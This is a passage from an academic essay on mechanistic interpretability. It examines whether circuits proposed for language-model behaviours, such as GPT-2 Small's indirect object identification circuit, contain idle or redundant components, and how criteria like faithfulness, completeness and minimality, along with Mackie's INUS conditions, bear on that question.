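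Resampling gives each part only values that it normally has. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* mentions two methods: causal scrubbing, which resamples for this reason, and optimal ablation, which uses the replacement value that distorts the network least. But a value that is normal for one part may not fit the values of the other parts. Suppose a neuron fires only when a and c differ, and also affects the output. On normal inputs a and c are always equal, so the neuron never fires. If resampling a makes it differ from c, the neuron fires and changes the output, so a seems to matter.

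The second choice in the table of runs also fails here, because it allows a and c to take their normal values separately. No other replacement value for a would avoid this, because any test that distinguishes a from c has to make them differ, and that difference activates the neuron.

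## Idle members of a proposed circuit in a language model

Researchers who propose a circuit list the components they take to be the mechanism for one behaviour. The list may leave out working parts or include idle ones, and Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested their own list for both faults in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 Small for continuing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a behaviour that Makelov and colleagues later studied in the same model. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of the sentence.

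### The 26 heads

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. A head may do something different at each position in a sentence, so Wang and colleagues counted head-position pairs, and their circuit contains 1.1 per cent of them. To their knowledge, their study was the largest attempt as of 2022 to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from input to output.

They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the model's score for "Mary" exceeded its score for "John". The average difference was 3.56, and "Mary" had the higher score in 99.3 per cent of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses the task as a benchmark, reports an accuracy of only about 80 per cent for the same model, perhaps because it counts an answer as correct only when "Mary" is the model's first choice among all words.

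Comparing just two names narrows the phenomenon. To ablate a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average still carries the information that a name comes next. The circuit can therefore explain why the model prefers Mary to John, but not why it names a person at all.

| Type of head | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
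| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | Signal that a name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Provide the same signal by another route, with help from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
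| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, they were surprised to find that the preference for Mary fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over. They included eight of these backup heads in the circuit, choosing those with the largest effects after the ablation and using a cut-off that they admit was arbitrary. Only four of the eight closely resemble name movers, and the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves. If the circuit has idle members, they are most likely to be among these backup heads.

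### What faithfulness and completeness leave open

Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average preference for Mary when researchers ablate everything outside C, and C∖K is the circuit without the heads in a set K. Wang and colleagues use three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
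- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The faithfulness gap was 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87 per cent of the model's preference. Adding any number of heads that make no difference to the output under any ablation would leave F(C) and the gap unchanged. The whole model has a faithfulness gap of zero, however many idle parts it contains.

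Completeness does not exclude idle heads either, because a circuit consisting of the whole model matches the model after every ablation. Completeness tests whether a circuit is missing parts. For example, if a model contains two identical sub-circuits and either is enough for the task, one of them is faithful by itself. But if we remove that one from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still performs the task.

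Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no backup or negative heads. The simpler circuit's faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. But it was less complete. When the researchers ablated whole classes of heads, the model did much better than the simpler circuit. They then searched for the most damaging sets K by adding one head at a time, and found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit and similarly large gaps for the simpler one. The full circuit therefore lacks something that the model can use when certain heads are missing.

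Requiring a stricter kind of faithfulness would not exclude idle heads. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish producing the same outputs as a model from matching its internal steps, which they call explanatory faithfulness. The second requirement is stricter because different procedures can produce the same outputs. But an explanation that includes an idle head can correctly predict that head's activations, and so still match the model's internal steps.

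### Minimality and Mackie's condition

Idle heads must therefore be excluded by minimality. The set K allows for backups. In the model with two identical sub-circuits, removing one part of the first changes nothing while the second is intact. If K is the whole second sub-circuit, removing the same part with K removed destroys the behaviour, so the part counts as a member of the circuit. Removing an idle head changes nothing, whichever set we choose as K.

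The criterion resembles Mackie's definition of an INUS condition, although Wang and colleagues do not refer to Mackie. Let X be the heads that remain after we remove both K and v. The criterion requires v to add something to at least one such X. Mackie's definition similarly requires a factor A to combine with at least one X to make a sufficient condition, where X alone would not suffice.

Mackie's definition counted the Manchester hooters as a cause, but the minimality criterion excludes idle correlates like them because it tests components by ablating them. The two definitions also differ in what a component v must contribute, as some of Wang and colleagues' results show. Attention heads are numbered by layer and position within the layer.

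| Head | Type | Heads already removed (K) | Preference with the head | Preference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | The other three S-inhibition heads | 1.01 | 0.24 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | The other negative head | 3.13 | 4.07 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | All other name movers and the negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 |

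(The value of 2.62 for the intact circuit does not fit the faithfulness gap, which implies 3.10, so it is safer to treat these figures as approximate.)

Head 9.0 changes the preference for Mary by 0.04, about 1 per cent of the model's original 3.56. Wang and colleagues conclude that every head in the circuit has a nontrivial impact of at least 1 per cent, and that they included no irrelevant heads. But the remaining circuit prefers Mary on average with or without head 9.0. If the phenomenon is simply preferring Mary, the head is redundant in this comparison. It is an INUS condition only of a more exactly specified phenomenon, such as preferring Mary by at least 0.43. A head that makes any difference above zero is an INUS condition of some phenomenon specified this way, so researchers have to decide how large a difference matters.

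The minimality score also doesn't show whether removing a head raises or lowers the preference. Removing head 10.7 raises it, so the head's absence contributes to a strong preference. This is not too strange for a negative head, since one could take the phenomenon to be the exact strength of the preference. Head 9.6 is odder because it is a name mover, yet the circuit did better without it. Other heads may have overcompensated for its loss.

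Finally, head 9.0 passes only in a circuit that has already lost most of its ability. A head might matter there because of an abnormal state created by the ablations, like the neuron that fires only when two normally equal activations differ. Failing to find a suitable K would also prove little. For each head, K could be any of about 33 million sets of the other 25 heads, and nobody can try every set in a large circuit.

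### Comparing connections with random ones

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, object that a score means little without something to compare it with. They tested six published circuits. Two were synthetic, in networks that a compiler had built from a known program. The other four were the circuit for indirect object identification and circuits for comparing years ("greater-than"), continuing a repeated sequence ("induction"), and completing the documentation of a computer program ("docstring").

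Their minimality test concerns connections between components, not whole heads:

1. Remove one connection from the circuit, and measure the average change in its performance.
2. Add a random path from input to output to the original circuit, and assume that this path is idle.
3. Remove one of the newly added connections, and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with many random paths (10,000 times for indirect object identification).
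5. Judge the original connection unnecessary if there is significant evidence that its effect does not exceed at least 90 per cent of the random ones.

A circuit fails the test if it contains even one unnecessary connection. Both synthetic circuits and the induction circuit passed, while the circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than failed. Shi and colleagues report conflicting results for the docstring circuit. It passes in their main results but fails in the appendix, where fewer than half of its connections differ significantly from random ones.

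They then removed connections from the failing circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect object identification circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit without making either circuit less faithful.

These connections may not be idle, because the test removes a connection while the rest of the circuit is in place. In the model with two identical sub-circuits, every connection in either one would look unnecessary. The circuit of Wang and colleagues includes eight backup heads that do little while the name movers work, so some of the removable 20 per cent may well belong to them. Removing the whole 20 per cent at once shows that these connections are not just copies of one another, but some could still be backups for connections that remain.

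Comparing connections with random paths is still sensible, because almost every part of a large network has some tiny effect. But the comparison assumes that the random paths are idle. If the proposed circuit omits a working part, a random path may pass through that part and improve performance. Working connections may then fail to exceed the effect of the random paths. In the docstring network, by contrast, the random connections had almost no effect, so a connection could exceed them while contributing very little.

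### Removing one component at a time

Many automatic methods for finding circuits start with the whole network, test each component in turn, and remove it if the circuit remains faithful without it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that this can keep unnecessary components. Their example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The output is 1 if an odd number of components have the value 1.

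| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, otherwise 0 |
| v₆ | always 0 |

v₂ and v₃ always have the same value, so they cancel, and so do v₄ and v₅. The output is therefore always x₂. Now take the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} and set the other components to 0. It gives the right output, and removing any one of the three makes it wrong. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right output by itself.

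Hadad and colleagues call a circuit *locally minimal* if removing any single component changes its output, and *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components does too. {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} are both subset-minimal and give the same output. Subset-minimality is the closest match to a minimally sufficient condition. Wang and colleagues' criterion would accept v₂ in the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}, because removing it alone changes the output.

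In logic, the difference between removing one factor and removing several does not arise, because conditions that suffice for a fire still suffice when we add a green front door. But adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as happens when v₂ is added to v₁. A sufficient condition has to produce the outcome whatever else is the case, whereas the faithfulness of v₁ depends only on what happens when the other five components are set to 0.

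Hadad and colleagues describe a property that comes closer to sufficiency. A *patching-robust* circuit remains faithful for a range of values of the components outside it. They prove that, if the range is wide enough and values from different runs can be freely combined, a robust circuit stays robust when components are added. Removing components one at a time then always ends in a subset-minimal circuit.

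They do not apply this to their own example, where it gives a surprising result. If v₂ and v₃ can take values from different runs, they no longer always cancel, and neither do v₄ and v₅. A robust circuit then has to include v₁ to v₅, and only v₆ is idle. If the components outside the circuit must all take their values from the same run, the pairs do cancel, and v₁ is enough. Whether v₂ and v₃ are surplus therefore depends on which combinations of values we allow, as it did for the dormant path in the copying network.

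Robustness is also slow to check. Hadad and colleagues checked it in small networks trained on four image datasets, using software that proves properties of networks. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits they found with zero or mean ablation were robust. Finding circuits that were all provably robust took three to ninety minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the ordinary methods.

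### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without any idle parts, the example contains more than one circuit that produces the right output. Méloux and colleagues, who found that several incompatible algorithms can pass a patching test, also counted the circuits in very small networks. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then tested each possible circuit by deleting all the neurons and connections outside it.

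They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer every time. On average, a circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", in 535.8 ways. In further networks, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

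These counts do not show how many real alternatives there are, because Méloux and colleagues did not require the circuits to be minimal. One working circuit and seven idle connections would produce 128 valid circuits, since each idle connection can be included or left out. The 85 circuits may therefore include many that consist of the same working circuit with different idle connections added.

In the toy network, the hidden units h1 and h2 always fire together. This example shows how to distinguish circuits padded with idle units from real alternative circuits. The table lists the circuits that match the network's output when we set every unit outside them to zero.

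| Outgoing weights of h1 and h2 | Matching circuits | Minimal circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | {h1}, {h1, h2} | {h1} |
| 1 and 1 | {h1}, {h2}, {h1, h2} | {h1}, {h2} |
| ½ and ½ | {h1, h2} | {h1, h2} |

With weights of 1 and 0, there are two matching circuits only because one of them includes the idle h2, and requiring minimality rules out that circuit. With weights of 1 and 1, two minimal circuits remain because either unit can produce the output without the other. An idle correlate cannot create a second minimal circuit, because it cannot produce the output without the working part.

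A regularity theorist can therefore count a component as a constituent if it belongs to at least one minimal circuit. This rule gives the right answer in all three rows. It also makes the existence of several circuits less troubling, since regularity theorists expect a phenomenon to have alternative sufficient conditions. But the rule also counts reserves such as the backup name movers as constituents, so researchers still need to look at ordinary runs to find out which alternative is operating.

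Most of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted raise a different problem. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, ½ or 1 when neither, one or both of its inputs are on. It computes "or" if ½ counts as "on", but "and" if ½ counts as "off". Removing idle parts won't settle which description to use, because the neuron isn't idle under either one. Defenders of a regularity account need to choose a description before they can apply their definition.

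### Surplus parts in recent circuits

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the variation between circuits in language models comes from redundant routes, and not only from idle parts. The study examined how models copy a repeated sequence. Given "A B C D" and later "A B C", the model should continue with "D". The researchers applied an automatic pruning method called ACDC to five models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control. Three runs for each combination of model and word set produced 75 circuits.

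The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections that the method had found for only one frequency band also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, this happens because the method has to keep one of several redundant routes, and small differences in the words can change which one it keeps. The connections not shared by most bands are therefore largely dispensable, but many are probably not idle, since they improve performance.

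One recommendation is to keep only the connections that appear in most runs. This is a practical way to find a stable core, but it can discard working parts. If three routes can each do the same job and the method keeps one at random in each run, each route appears in about a third of the runs, so none appears in most.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found that a common way of testing circuits conceals what is in them. Researchers often list particular connections but then test the circuit with every outgoing connection of the components involved. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with testing only the listed connections. The unlisted connections clearly contributed much of the accuracy, so the fault in these circuits was that their lists omitted working parts.

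Other models may have fewer alternative circuits. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for the concept of animacy in four models. After removing each circuit's connections from the model, the researchers ran the same search again and found almost nothing. This is good evidence that the models had no separate backup circuit that the method could detect. But removing the original circuit would also have damaged any alternative that shared some of its connections, and the result does not show that every connection in the original was needed.

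*Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies networks that find formulas to fit data. It reports that an extra pruning step rarely made its circuits smaller, which suggests that the circuits contained few idle components. But the minimality check patches one component at a time, so it could miss a pair whose effects cancel, like v₂ and v₃.

Some methods try to keep surplus parts out of a circuit from the start. *IBCircuit* (2026) tries to exclude both irrelevant and redundant components by rewarding a circuit for carrying information about the output and penalising it for carrying too much information from the rest of the network. The distinction between irrelevant and redundant components matters for a theory of constitution, because one of two working copies of a component is redundant but still relevant. A method that drops one copy produces a smaller circuit that fails the completeness test.

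The result also depends on how much loss of performance researchers accept. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the choice of measure and threshold can strongly affect which circuit a method finds. It partly avoids the problem by scoring each connection instead of counting it as in or out. These scores suit the small contributions that Wang and colleagues measured.

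How much an idle member matters depends on how the circuit is used. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) change components outside a circuit to create new versions of a model that should still work in the same way. For this purpose, it is safer to include too many components in the circuit than too few. If the circuit includes an idle head by mistake, they leave that head unchanged and only miss some possible versions, but if it omits a working head, they may alter that head and create a model that works differently.
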